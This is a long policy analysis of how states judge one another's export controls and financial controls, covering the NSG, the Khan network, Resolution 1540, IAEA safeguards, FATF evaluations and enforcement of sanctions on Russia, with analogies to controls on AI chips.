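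Membership has proved harder to get. India applied in May 2016, and the group discussed its application in Seoul the following month without reaching a decision. According to World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership* (2016), India's foreign ministry blamed "procedural hurdles persistently raised by one country" and said that most of the members who spoke had supported India. A Chinese spokesperson replied that the group was still divided and that China's position applied to every state outside the NPT. Four months earlier, Hibbs had written that no member had ever used its own national interest or policies as a reason to block a candidate. China would say that this is still true, since it was defending the treaty.

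India joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016, Wassenaar in 2017 and the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological goods, in 2018. All three decide by consensus and consider a candidate's export controls, and China belongs to none of them. India's admission suggests that doubts about its customs officers are not what keeps it out of the NSG, though it doesn't prove that India enforces its controls well, because those groups rely on much the same kind of self-description. The EurAsian Times' *China’s “Nuclear Veto” Remains India’s Greatest NSG Obstacle*, from February 2026, identifies China as still the main barrier. That June, India was still collecting statements of support from governments such as Slovakia's, according to The Tribune's *Slovakia reaffirms "constructive approach" for India's Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*.

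Supporters of India's entry see the group as a way to bring every capable supplier under common rules, so they think India's capacity should count most. Opponents see membership as a reward for states that gave up nuclear weapons, so they think admitting India would weaken the NPT however good its controls are. IDSA's *India and NSG*, from an Indian defence research institute, describes the American solution, which was to treat the group's five membership factors as optional and admit India on its record. Hibbs preferred general benchmarks for all candidates outside the treaty, because he thought a special case would invite members to bargain over matters unrelated to export controls. One benchmark he suggested was a record of prosecuting export control violators, a test of enforcement that the five factors don't include.

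### How the Khan network passed through Malaysia and Dubai

While the suppliers were refining their rules, a private network was selling the means to enrich uranium. Its central figure was Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s and later ran the laboratory that enriched uranium for Pakistan's bomb. Enrichment uses centrifuges, fast-spinning tubes that separate out the kind of uranium used in weapons, and a weapons programme needs thousands of them. Khan built up a circle of European engineers and middlemen to obtain parts for Pakistan, then used it to supply Iran, Libya and North Korea. He confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004 but withdrew the confession in 2008.

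The Malaysian police investigated their country's part in the trade, and Iran Watch's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004) reproduces their findings. Much of the account comes from B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who had met Khan while selling air conditioning to his laboratory. Tahir told the police that in 1994 or 1995 he had sent two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran through Dubai, and that an Iranian had paid about $3 million in cash for them. Libya approached Khan in 1997. Complete centrifuges could be flown from Pakistan, but Libya wanted thousands more, so the network needed a factory.

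Tahir placed the order with Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a Malaysian company with about 30 permanent staff that made parts for cars and the oil industry. He also sent the company a Swiss consultant, who chose and installed the machine tools. Staff noticed that the consultant took back each drawing once the part was finished and erased the copies on the computer, but they accepted his explanation that he was protecting trade secrets. Between December 2002 and August 2003, the factory sent 14 types of part to Dubai in four consignments.

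On 4 October 2003 officials searched a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, in the Italian port of Taranto. They found five containers bound for Libya, with about 25,000 aluminium parts in wooden boxes marked with SCOPE's logo. American and British intelligence had tipped off the German government, which asked the shipowner to divert the vessel. By then the consignment had passed through at least three jurisdictions, and none had stopped it.

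| Step | What happened | Why nobody stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Metal, bought in Singapore | The factory bought 300 tonnes of aluminium from a German company's subsidiary | The alloys were too weak to appear on the suppliers' dual-use list |
| Manufacture in Malaysia | A consultant directed the work from drawings he kept to himself | Malaysia had no law on the transfer of sensitive designs, and the staff believed the parts were for the oil industry |
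| Export to Dubai | The parts left in four consignments | Malaysia required no export licence for dual-use goods |
| Re-export from Dubai | Tahir sent the parts on to Libya | The United Arab Emirates (UAE) had no general export control law until 2007 |
| Voyage to Libya | The ship carried the parts into the Mediterranean | Only foreign intelligence revealed what was on board |

The factory's parent company, Scomi Group, denied knowing what the parts were for and said the buyer in Dubai had never identified their use. A spokeswoman told The Washington Times (2004) that the company had no duty to inform the government of such exports beyond routine customs procedures. If she was right about the law, an honest company could have shipped the parts without any Malaysian official considering their use. In Dawn's *Malaysia to investigate N-related supply*, however, a company representative said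 the buyer had told them the order was for the oil and gas industry, which does not quite fit the parent company's statement. The police cleared the company of wrongdoing, but an outsider might not give that finding full weight because the factory's majority shareholder was the prime minister's son, according to the Taipei Times (2004). The same paper quoted a Malaysian official who rejected the CIA director's description of the plant as one of the network's largest.

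A licensing law might not have been enough. When the police showed photographs of the seized parts to Malaysia's nuclear licensing board, its experts replied that the parts could belong to many industrial or household devices, even though the experts already knew what foreign intelligence suspected. A licensing officer reviewing an ordinary application from an oil services company would have had much less information. A catch-all control would have helped only if someone had warned the officer, and American and British intelligence officers first briefed the Malaysian police on 10 November 2003, five weeks after the search in Taranto.

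That briefing gave Malaysia the kind of specific tip that tests a partner's will. Within three days the prime minister had ordered a detailed investigation, and the government later shared its findings with the IAEA. But Malaysia had no suitable export offence to charge Tahir with. In May 2004 the government detained him under a security law that allowed imprisonment without trial, and it released him in 2008.

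Goods could still pass through Dubai after the seizure. Tahir told the police that two weeks later he had moved electrical equipment through the emirate to Libya for a Turkish supplier, and that it arrived without difficulty. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, described a free trade zone with hundreds of front companies and blamed the UAE and Malaysia, among others, for failing to enforce tough export controls.

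Weak laws were only part of the reason Khan's network used Malaysia. Salisbury (2018), in *Exploring the use of ‘third countries’ in proliferation networks*, compared Khan's use of the country with Iranian and North Korean activity there, and found that a country's level of development and the traffickers' personal connections often mattered as much as lax regulation. Tahir had married a Malaysian and become a permanent resident, and a poorer country might not have had a workshop capable of making the parts. Several others the police named came from Switzerland, Germany, Britain and Turkey, all NSG members by then. Their governments had the laws that Malaysia lacked, but the police report says that they too were unaware of what the parts were for.

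The UAE has since tightened its rules. Traders now need a separate permit, valid for 60 days, for each shipment of dual-use goods, including shipments from free zones, according to Al Tamimi & Company's *Navigating Export Controls*. NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear threats, noted that illicit traffickers turned more to Malaysian ports after conditions in Dubai changed. If so, the reform moved some of the trade from Dubai to Malaysia. Illicit trade through the UAE also continued. In 2020 BIS put a UAE trading company on the Entity List, alleging that it had tried to obtain American goods for Pakistan's nuclear programme and had given false information during an end-use check. Wisconsin Project's *Sidestepping Sanctions* describes the wider network as still buying.

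### A duty on every state

The Khan network had run through countries that belonged to no supplier group. The UN Security Council responded in April 2004 by unanimously adopting Resolution 1540, which is binding on all UN members. States must not help non-state actors (people or groups acting without a state's lawful authority) to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also pass and enforce laws that forbid such actors to make, acquire, transport or use these weapons.

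The resolution also requires each state to account for and secure sensitive items, protect them physically, police its borders, and maintain export controls that cover transit, transshipment, re-export, financing and end users. States must impose criminal or civil penalties on violators. Nearly every gap in the Khan table corresponds to one of these requirements.

Some governments objected that fifteen Council members had no right to legislate for the rest of the world. Supporters answered that a treaty would take years to negotiate and would bind only those who joined, leaving out the kind of state that traffickers look for. Acting quickly left the resolution vague. It repeatedly calls for "appropriate effective" measures without defining either word, so a government with two licensing officers and one with two hundred can both say that they comply.

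States report to a committee of the Council on what they have done to carry out the resolution, and the committee's experts enter the results in a matrix for each country. The rows list the measures that the resolution requires, such as control of brokering or transshipment. The columns cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and separate the legal framework from the penalties that enforce it. The experts mark a cell with an X when they find a relevant law or measure, usually in the state's own report or in official publications.

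An X in the 1540 Committee's matrices means that someone found a relevant document. A general customs act might be enough for a mark under border control even if officers have never searched a container for dual-use goods. The enforcement columns mostly record whether the law provides for a penalty, not whether a court has ever imposed one. The committee says that the matrices are not a tool for measuring compliance and that an X does not necessarily show that a state has fully met its obligation. Its experts visit a country only when the government invites them.

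Empty cells are more useful because they show that the experts could find no law, which is a good reason to offer a government help with drafting one. The committee uses the matrices partly to match states that need assistance with states that can give it. The fact that a state has reported to the committee is also weak evidence by itself. Salisbury cites a report that Malaysia sent in October 2004, more than five years before its parliament passed a comprehensive export control law.

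### Nuclear accounts and independent inspectors

Under the IAEA's standard agreement with NPT members that have no nuclear weapons, each state must run its own system of accounting for and controlling nuclear material. The national authority collects measurements from plant operators and reports them to the agency. The agency must make full use of that system and avoid duplicating it unnecessarily, but it must also verify the results itself. Its inspectors count and weigh items, take samples for analysis, and use seals and cameras to keep track of the material between visits.

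The basic calculation is bookkeeping. If a plant starts the year with 400 kilograms of plutonium, receives 300 and ships 290, it should have 410. If its next stocktaking finds 406, 4 kilograms are unaccounted for. Plutonium sticks to pipes and every measurement has some error, so a difference of this size may be innocent. The agency defines a "significant quantity" of plutonium as 8 kilograms, roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb.

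Such a balance can reveal only as much as the accuracy of the state's and its operators' measurements allows. Suppose the inspectors set their alarm level so that a plant that diverts nothing triggers it in 5 percent of years, and that measurement errors follow a bell curve.

| | Good measurements | Poor measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the yearly balance | 2 kg | 5 kg |
| Alarm level | 3.3 kg | 8.2 kg |
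| Chance of noticing that 8 kg have gone | 99% | 48% |

With poor accounts, a bomb's worth of material could go missing and the yearly balance would miss it about half the time. Inspectors can make up for this with more visits, more samples and closer surveillance, all of which cost money. The standard agreement therefore lets the agency adjust its inspections to the quality of the national system. The agency considers whether the national authority is independent of the plants it supervises, how promptly reports arrive, and how well they agree with the agency's own findings. States with good records can receive fewer inspections, but they are never exempt.

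Of these regimes, International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards offer the most developed answer to the problem of trusting a partner, because the agency relies on a state's records but also has the right to test them. Inspectors could take a similar approach to AI chips by checking a random sample. In 2020 the IAEA also began COMPASS, a programme to help states strengthen their national nuclear accounting authorities. Malaysia was one of the seven countries in its pilot phase.

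Accounting can miss secret activity, though, because it starts from what a state declares. Iraq kept a secret programme alongside its declared plants until 1991, and from 1997 the agency asked states to accept an additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access. Even with the protocol, inspectors would not easily have caught the Malaysian factory, because it handled aluminium, which is not nuclear material, and Libya was already a member of the NPT with an inspection agreement in force.

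### Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act

Malaysia's parliament passed the Strategic Trade Act in April 2010, days before the prime minister attended a nuclear security summit in Washington. It took effect in 2011. The Act covers export, transit, transshipment, brokering and the electronic transfer of technology. It has a catch-all control and a list of items modelled on the European Union's. The trade ministry issues most permits, while agencies such as the nuclear licensing board handle goods in their own fields. Penalties included long prison terms and, where an offence led to someone's death, the death penalty.

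On paper this closed the gaps that Tahir had used inside Malaysia, but it came more than six years after the *BBC China* seizure. Drafting a permit system for a large trading economy takes work, but neighbouring Singapore had passed such a law in 2002, and Malaysia's leaders had evidently not treated the matter as urgent. American pressure may have changed that. In November 2009 a senior US official visited the trade ministry, the central bank and the nuclear licensing board in Kuala Lumpur, according to a leaked cable cited by Salisbury.

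The results since then are mixed. Malaysia said that in 2011 it had intercepted a North Korean arms shipment bound for Thailand, which suggests that its officers could act when they had reason to. But in 2017 Reuters, drawing on a UN report, described a North Korean intelligence agency running an arms business out of Malaysia. The trade ministry publishes lists of restricted and prohibited end users, which companies must check, according to Mondaq's *The Nvidia Chip Scandal*. In 2025 the ministry used the Act again to require permits for exports of American AI chips.

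Salisbury cites a 2015 study by King's College London of 122 cases of illicit Iranian procurement. Thirty-eight involved China, 13 the UAE, six the United States, five Austria and four Spain. Only three involved Malaysia alone, and two involved Malaysia together with Singapore. Investigators find more cases where they look harder, so the figures partly reflect detection and do not show where most trafficking happens. Still, China's place at the top fits the doubts that NSG members had when they admitted it in 2004.

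### Paying for capacity, and measuring it

Governments that want their partners to enforce controls better often pay to train them. The main American programme is the State Department's Export Control and Related Border Security (EXBS) programme. It began in the late 1990s, largely to stop weapons materials leaking from the former Soviet Union, and later expanded to more than 60 countries, including transshipment hubs. Its advisers help governments draft laws, train licensing officers and prosecutors, teach customs staff to recognise dual-use goods, and provide inspection equipment and licensing software. The aid covers almost every office that the diverted server passed through in the earlier example.

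The European Union runs a similar effort, now known as the Partner-to-Partner programme. Germany's licensing office carried out much of the early work, sending officials from member states to teach their counterparts abroad. Trainees can then call these officials when an unusual application arrives, which is an advantage over a consultant's seminar. The EU also funds regional centres, set up from 2010, that help countries coordinate their work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

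EXBS has used a survey of more than 400 points to decide what a country needs. The survey covers the country's laws, licensing, enforcement, contact with industry and adherence to international regimes, and produces a score that officials can compare from year to year. Its length helps it find specific gaps, such as a missing power to detain goods in transit. As a measure of success, the score has a milder form of the UN matrices' weakness, because it can rise quickly when a country passes a new statute but may not fall when its customs service quietly stops searching.

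In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined US efforts against networks like Khan's and concluded that the agencies needed better data on where the proliferation risks lay and what their programmes had achieved. Part of the difficulty is that counting the officers who attended a course is easier than finding out, two years later, whether they still work at the port. Seizure counts would not settle whether the training worked either. A fairer test would be to send dummy consignments through a port, with the agreement of a few senior officials there, and see how many the trained officers stop. This would cost little compared with the training, but few governments would want the results published.

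Funding has also become less certain. In January 2025 the new US administration paused most foreign assistance for a review, including State Department programmes such as EXBS unless officials granted an exception. Later that year the department merged its nonproliferation bureau, which managed EXBS, with its arms control bureau. Congress funds EXBS one year at a time, so a partner building a licensing office over five years cannot count on American help throughout. The EU's outreach in 2026 draws on a seven-year budget that runs to the end of 2027, which lets its trainers plan further ahead but does not make the programme larger.

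## The Financial Action Task Force's country evaluations

Governments examine one another's controls on money much more closely than their controls on goods. In 1989 the G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to fight money laundering, which means disguising the proceeds of crime as honest income. FATF later began to combat the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction as well. More than 200 jurisdictions now belong to FATF or to one of the regional bodies modelled on it. These organisations send experts from some member states to examine others, a process called mutual evaluation.

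### Two grades

Each evaluation grades a state on technical compliance and effectiveness. Technical compliance covers the laws, powers and institutions that FATF's 40 Recommendations call for, such as a duty on banks to identify their customers. Assessors rate the state on each recommendation, from compliant to non-compliant. Effectiveness covers what these measures achieve. Assessors rate it as high, substantial, moderate or low on 11 outcomes, such as whether investigators pursue money launderers and courts punish them.

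The assessors' manual from FATF (2024) puts the burden of proof on the state. If a government does not produce evidence that its system works, assessors must conclude that the system doesn't work. Withholding evidence therefore lowers a government's grade, but a low grade doesn't show whether the government was unable or unwilling to do better.

Assessors should not treat effectiveness as a matter of statistics. FATF warns them that a high level of output does not always help to achieve the intended result, and counting seizures has the same problem. Weak courts or widespread corruption may explain a low grade, but assessors must not accept them as an excuse.

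The two grades often differ. In 2022 FATF reported that 76 percent of countries had satisfactory laws and institutions, up from 36 percent in 2012, but results lagged behind. A&O Shearman's *Financial Action Task Force publishes report on effectiveness* lists the weak points, including identifying companies' real owners and prosecuting money launderers.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Under FATF's (2024) procedures, an evaluation starts with the state's own account of its risks. The government sends this to the assessors seven months before they visit, along with an update on its laws. The assessors also consult other sources, then decide which areas deserve the most attention.

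During an evaluation, FATF asks other members how the state under review has responded to their requests for help. The state can read the replies and answer them. An export control regime could collect similar evidence, since governments that sent tips about smuggled goods know which tips their partner ignored.

The assessment team usually has about five members, including legal, financial and law enforcement specialists from other governments. They first review the state's laws remotely, before they visit. Only laws in force by the end of the visit count, so a government gets no credit for a bill still before parliament. About four months before the visit, the state sends its evidence on all 11 outcomes.

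The visit usually takes 13 to 16 working days, including nine or ten days of meetings with ministries, police, supervisors and companies. Assessors can speak to banks without officials in the room. But they mostly interview people, preferably in one location to save time, so they rely more on what people tell them than IAEA inspectors do.

At least 29 weeks pass between the visit and the debate in FATF's plenary, the meeting of all its members. The state comments on two drafts. Reviewers from other countries check whether the grades are consistent with earlier evaluations, but they cannot change the report. Every member receives the draft six weeks before the plenary and can propose issues for discussion. The plenary then spends three or four hours on the report.

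FATF members can change the assessors' draft report only by consensus, so one ally of the evaluated country cannot soften a grade on its own. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, by contrast, consensus lets one member block a new control. FATF has also suspended Russia's membership.

After a final consistency check, FATF publishes the report with a list of key actions for the state to complete within three years. For example, FATF's June 2026 plenary adopted reports on Canada and Türkiye (FATF 2026). States with good grades report on their own progress. For states with weaker grades, experts from other countries analyse what the government has done, and FATF refers the weakest to the group that manages its public lists.

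### Evidence on weapons financing

The eleventh outcome is the closest to export controls. It concerns whether a state stops people and companies involved in spreading weapons of mass destruction from raising, moving and using money.

| Evidence that assessors may ask for | What it can help them judge |
|---|---|
| Investigations into sanctions breaches, and cases in which officials froze or seized assets | Whether officials use their powers |
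| Number of frozen accounts and value of the assets | Whether banks find the money, though a low figure may mean there was little to find |
| Time between a UN listing and the freezing of assets | Whether the law and the agencies can act quickly |
| The state's assessment of how people might evade the sanctions | Whether officials understand the local risks |
| Policy meetings and joint cases among agencies | Whether information reaches those who need it |
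| Frequency of checks on banks, guidance to them, and penalties for breaches | Whether supervisors enforce the rules on private companies |

Assessors may also ask whether investigators can identify the owners of front companies, whether agencies share intelligence, and whether they have enough staff. The time taken to freeze assets seems to me the most useful of this evidence. The UN supplies the name and the date, so a slow response is hard to blame on a lack of information.

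Despite its broader title, the outcome covers only financial sanctions that the UN Security Council has imposed on particular people and organisations. A bank that handled payment for a diverted AI server would not lower its country's grade unless someone on a UN sanctions list was involved. A top grade on this outcome is therefore little evidence that a state can enforce export controls.

### How a state gets onto the grey list

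FATF keeps two public lists. Jurisdictions on the grey list are under increased monitoring, and their governments have promised to fix serious weaknesses. FATF asks other countries to take special precautions against those on the black list, currently Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

A state enters the review process if it meets any one of four tests. Two cover its laws, and require poor ratings on at least 15 of the 40 recommendations or on at least three of six central ones. The other two cover results, and require low grades on six of the 11 outcomes, or low or moderate grades on nine, with at least two of them low. A state with flawless laws could therefore still enter review, for example with seven moderate grades and two low ones.

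FATF gives priority to its own members, to high-income countries, and to countries with more than $10 billion in broad money (roughly cash and bank deposits). These countries normally have a year to act before FATF decides whether to list them publicly. Some presumably reform during that year to stay off the list, and studies that look only at listed countries miss those reforms.

A state that stops making progress may face a stronger public warning and eventually the black list. In October 2026 FATF expressed significant concern about Vietnam's pace of reform and said it would consider next steps unless the country made tangible improvements by the next plenary, according to *International cooperation*, from the Finnish financial supervisor FIN-FSA.

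### What listing costs

The grey list works mainly through banks, whose regulators expect them to take it into account, though it does not prohibit any transaction. After the October 2026 changes, for example, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit told American institutions to consider FATF's position when reviewing their policies, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). Banks may then ask more questions about payments from a listed country, or stop dealing with banks there.

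The effect of FATF listing on investment is hard to measure because FATF lists countries with weak institutions, which investors might avoid anyway. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, studied 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, using machine learning to choose which of many other influences on investment to control for. It found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP when FATF listed a country. Some earlier studies had found little or no effect.

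*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, covers 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the list. It estimates that inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. It also compares flows just before and just after FATF published its decision, and finds a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points.

For a country that produces $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, the 2026 estimates imply a loss of $325 million to $650 million in quarterly inflows. The 2021 estimate implies about $1.9 billion. I put more weight on the smaller figures as a measure of the listing's own effect, because Lagarda and Verastegui tried to separate it from what investors had already done during the evaluation. For the same reason, the smaller figures probably understate the cost of the whole process.

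The fall in inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries that were more open to trade. After FATF removed a country from the list, only 40 to 70 percent of the lost inflows returned. Lagarda and Verastegui suggest that banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. Lasting losses make governments keener to avoid the list, but they also penalize a country after it has fixed the problem.

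### Monaco and the United Arab Emirates

Monaco, a small principality with a large private banking sector, had been on the grey list since June 2024, according to NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026). FATF mostly demanded results. It wanted Monaco to ask other countries more often to find and seize criminal assets, impose tougher penalties for breaking the rules, and seize more suspect property at home. Monaco also had to strengthen its financial intelligence unit, which analyses reports of suspicious transactions, and give its prosecutors and investigating judges more resources.

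By June 2026, FATF had given Monaco's reforms preliminary approval, but the country still had to pass an on-site assessment (Tanti, 2026, *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list*). FATF removed Monaco from its grey list on 30 October, after what HelloMonaco's *Principality Secures Exit from FATF Grey List* (2026) described as two years of sweeping reforms.

Under FATF's procedures, at least five reviewers make the on-site visit, which normally lasts two days. They have to confirm that the reforms are in place, that the state is sustaining them, and that its leaders are committed to continuing. In two days, reviewers can meet a minister and see whether new staff are working, but they can't establish whether prosecutors will keep bringing difficult cases once the pressure has gone.

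The removal of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in February 2024, less than two years after its listing, was more controversial. That April the European Parliament voted against a plan to take the UAE off the European Union's own list of high-risk countries. Its members pointed to evidence that the UAE was doing too little about evasion of sanctions on Russia.

FATF and the Parliament may both have been right. Western sanctions on Russia do not come from the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, so a state can meet FATF's standard on financial sanctions without enforcing the Western ones. It could also meet the standard without enforcing American controls on AI chips.

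### Do better grades mean less dirty money?

Neither study of the grey list measured crime. Lagarda and Verastegui state that their results concern pressure on governments and banks, and do not show whether money laundering fell. Kida and Paetzold checked whether money had moved to informal channels by looking at the part of a country's international payments that statisticians cannot explain. This unexplained part rose slightly when FATF listed a country, but not by enough to account for the lost inflows. Lagarda and Verastegui also note that people may switch to money transfer businesses or to stablecoins (digital tokens tied to an ordinary currency), and their data do not cover either. If so, listing may push some transactions into channels where investigators see less.

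A direct test of the grades would compare them with the amount of money laundered through each country, but nobody has a dependable figure for that. Reviewers can check whether assessors graded two countries by the same standard, but not whether the better grade went to the country with less laundering.

Critics also say that governments perform for the assessors. Lagarda and Verastegui cite a 2025 study by Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argued that listing can trap developing economies in cycles of superficial compliance. FATF's process leaves room for this because a government knows the date of the visit long in advance and chooses which successful cases to present. It can also raise its conviction count by prosecuting petty offenders while leaving the biggest launderers alone.

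Efforts a state makes to impress evaluators may still do some good. After the Toshiba scandal, Japan had strong reasons to impress Washington, and it did hire more export licensing officers. But such efforts may not last. FATF can demand a new report if a state's enforcement deteriorates significantly, but other members or the secretariat must first notice.

FATF has tried to fix some of these problems in the round of evaluations that began in 2024. FATF's *The 2022 and 2013 Methodologies for Assessing Technical Compliance* explains that assessors now focus more on the greatest risks, so a state should gain less from easy convictions. The cycle is now six years, down from about ten on average. The three-year deadline for key actions is also new, and FATF (2022) warns that states that miss it will automatically face further measures. The least developed countries normally get two years instead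 of one before a decision on listing, which allows somewhat for their limited capacity.

The plenary considered the first two reports of the new round, on Belgium and Malaysia, in October 2025 (FATF 2025). Reports on Austria, Italy and Singapore followed in February 2026. Belgium and Malaysia have until late 2028 to complete their key actions, so it is too early to know whether the new deadlines work.

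### What export controls would need

To copy this system, export control regimes would first need an agreed standard for results. Resolution 1540 does not contain one, whereas FATF describes a working system for each of its outcomes and provides a set of questions. Drafting similar outcomes for AI chips would be fairly easy. They might include officials being able to account for the servers they have licensed and acting promptly on tips. Getting governments to adopt them would be much harder. Almost every government says it opposes money laundering, but the chip controls are aimed mainly at China, and many of the states whose help they require want to keep trading with it.

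Assessors would also need access that, unlike the 1540 Committee's, does not depend on a new invitation each time. FATF discourages refusal by subjecting states to the review process that can lead to the grey list if they stay outside FATF and its regional bodies or do not allow timely publication of their reports.

Publishing the reports would let companies and other governments act on them, but a report on a port's weaknesses could also help smugglers choose their route. Export control assessors could publish grades and deadlines while leaving out details such as which terminals lack scanners. FATF runs a similar risk with money launderers, and it keeps confidential information out of its published reports.

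Finally, a bad report would need to have consequences for the state. FATF can rely on thousands of banks that regulators already hold responsible for their risky customers. For AI chips, licensing governments could require extra checks on sales to badly graded hubs. Far fewer companies sell advanced chips than move money across borders, so governments would have fewer firms to supervise. But a handful of governments would then control the penalty, and a hub might reasonably suspect that its grade depended on its relations with them.

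## The sanctions coalition against Russia

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, dozens of governments adopted similar bans on exports to Russia. They have enforced these bans unevenly and have struggled to stop goods from reaching Russia through countries outside the coalition.

The United States announced its bans on 24 February and the European Union followed a day later. *Using the financial system to enforce export controls* (Hilgenstock, Ribakova and colleagues, 2024), a joint study by the Brussels think tank Bruegel and the Kyiv School of Economics (KSE), lists twelve coalition members, counting the EU as one: the United States, the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Norway and Switzerland.

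BIS (2023) counted 39 members and described them as having "substantially similar controls". That phrase refers to the laws a government has passed, much like the test for Wassenaar minus one. Russia is not a member of the coalition, so it cannot block new controls as it can in Wassenaar.

### A list in the language of customs

The coalition got around the mismatch between control lists and tariff codes by listing its priority goods by tariff code. BIS's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024), developed with the EU, Japan and Britain, contains 50 six-digit codes for goods that Russia seeks for its weapons programmes. The top tier covers integrated circuits, which guide precision weapons and which Russia cannot make in sufficient quality. Lower tiers include radio equipment, bearings and computer-controlled machine tools like those Toshiba once sold to the Soviet Union.

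The codes are broad. One covers processors and controllers of every kind, so an officer who sees it on a form can't tell a missile component from a washing machine part. But shared codes let analysts in any country add up the trade in the same goods, and most of the evidence below depends on those codes.

Members also tried to coordinate enforcement. Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States formed an enforcement partnership in June 2023, and WorldECR (2023) reported that they issued joint guidance warning exporters about unusual buying patterns outside the coalition. The EU had appointed a sanctions envoy, the former diplomat David O'Sullivan, at the end of 2022. He travelled to Turkey, the UAE and Central Asia to ask governments to stop re-exporting the listed goods, and senior American officials made similar trips.

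### Where the goods went

Hilgenstock and colleagues used records of individual Russian imports to track the 50 groups of goods. Before the bans, Russia imported an average of $1.08 billion of these goods a month. The average fell to $0.59 billion from March to July 2022, then recovered to $1.06 billion. In 2023 Russia imported $12.5 billion of these goods, 2 percent less than before the invasion.

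| Place of final shipment to Russia | Share in 2021 | Share in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition members | 50.9% | 5.7% |
| Mainland China | 27.2% | 56.3% |
| Hong Kong | 14.4% | 19.3% |
| Turkey | 0.2% | 5.7% |
| UAE | 0.4% | 4.2% |

Coalition members had almost stopped shipping the goods themselves, so their border controls worked in that narrow sense. But companies headquartered in coalition countries still accounted for 40 percent of the 2023 imports by value. Most of these goods came from factories outside the coalition and reached Russia through intermediaries without crossing a coalition border. Coalition producers made 95 percent of the foreign parts that Ukrainian investigators identified in Russian weapons. To explain this, Hilgenstock and colleagues suggest that Russia may be unable to replace Western parts, or may never have needed to.

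The difference between re-export and substitution matters when judging partners. A Western chip that reaches Russia through Dubai has evaded someone's controls, but a Chinese bearing that replaces a German one has not, because China never agreed to the ban. Ito (2026) tried to separate the two in *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia*. Ito estimated that the embargoes cut EU exports of high-priority goods to Russia by 93 percent. Exports of sanctioned goods to Russia from three Caspian countries (Azerbaijan, Iran and Kazakhstan) rose by 63 percent, and those from China, India and Turkey mostly rose too. Ito found only limited evidence that the countries that sold more of a product to Russia had also bought more of it from the EU.

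That result suggests that new suppliers did more than smugglers to undo the embargo, but Ito's test covers only goods that leave the EU. It cannot detect a Western company's chip shipped from an Asian factory to Hong Kong and on to Moscow. Substitution should also be harder for the most advanced AI chips, which few companies can make, so diversion would matter more for them.

### What the newest figures changed

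Russia has made its imports hard to measure. It stopped publishing detailed trade data in 2022, and since 2014 it has treated some information about its dual-use trade as a state secret, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Preventing Russian Export Control and Sanctions Evasion* (2024). Analysts therefore often rely on what other countries report selling to Russia.

On that basis the controls looked successful. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), a quarterly KSE publication, reported in April that Russia's reported imports of the listed goods had been down by more than half for an extended period. China supplied about three quarters of what remained. Chinese customs data also showed a modest decline, with exports of the goods to Russia falling about 7 percent from a year earlier to $1.9 billion in the first half of 2025, according to the Warsaw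 research centre OSW.

In October 2026, KSE's *Official trade statistics may not fully reflect the true volume* compared official statistics with records of individual imports, and much of the apparent fall in Russia's imports disappeared. Imports in 2023 may have matched or exceeded the pre-war level before declining in 2024. The gap between the two sources was $5–6 billion for Hong Kong and $6–7 billion for China, but less than $1 billion for coalition members. Hong Kong's recorded exports to Russia had more than halved since the invasion, while the actual volume may have doubled. Nearly all of China's gap was in microelectronics, the only category in which estimated imports have consistently exceeded pre-war levels.

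The official figures were least reliable for the goods and places that mattered most. A coalition that relied on Hong Kong's own statistics would have praised it for a fall that probably never happened. The import records have gaps too, especially after 2023, which makes the decline in 2024 less certain than the recovery before it. China's exports to Russia rose by more than 20 percent in the first half of 2026, to $61 billion, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute, but that total includes cars and clothing as well as chips, so it is only suggestive.

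### One EU law, 27 enforcers

EU sanctions regulations apply directly in every member state, so a company in Lisbon and one in Helsinki face the same ban. But each country's police, customs service, prosecutors and courts must enforce the ban, and until recently each country decided for itself whether a violation was a crime.

Trade data suggest that results differed between coalition members. Risinger and colleagues found that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Finland and Sweden were generally the slowest to cut ties with the Russian market. They were also the most likely to redirect sales of the listed goods to Russia's partners in the Eurasian customs union, which includes Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Three months later, Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) found in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* that Sweden, Latvia and the United States accounted for most of the rise in network equipment exports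 to the customs union, while the Netherlands, Russia's main supplier before the war, showed no such pattern. A rise like this is grounds for suspicion but doesn't prove evasion, since Kazakh firms that used to buy through Russian distributors may now buy directly.

Penalties vary as well. The law firm Bracewell compiled enforcement actions from the first seven months of 2026, including these:

| Country | Conduct | Result |
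|---|---|---|
| Germany | 65 consignments of industrial equipment, worth €830,000 | Four years in prison for each of two businessmen |
| Germany | 111 armoured luxury cars | Six years for the main defendant, and about €20 million confiscated |
| Finland | 135 trucks and 29 trailers, worth about €17 million | Three years and eight months, and €6.6 million forfeited |
| France | A tanker carrying Russian oil and gas | Fine of €1 million |
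| Britain (outside the EU) | Services to a sanctioned Russian airline | Fine of about £1 million |

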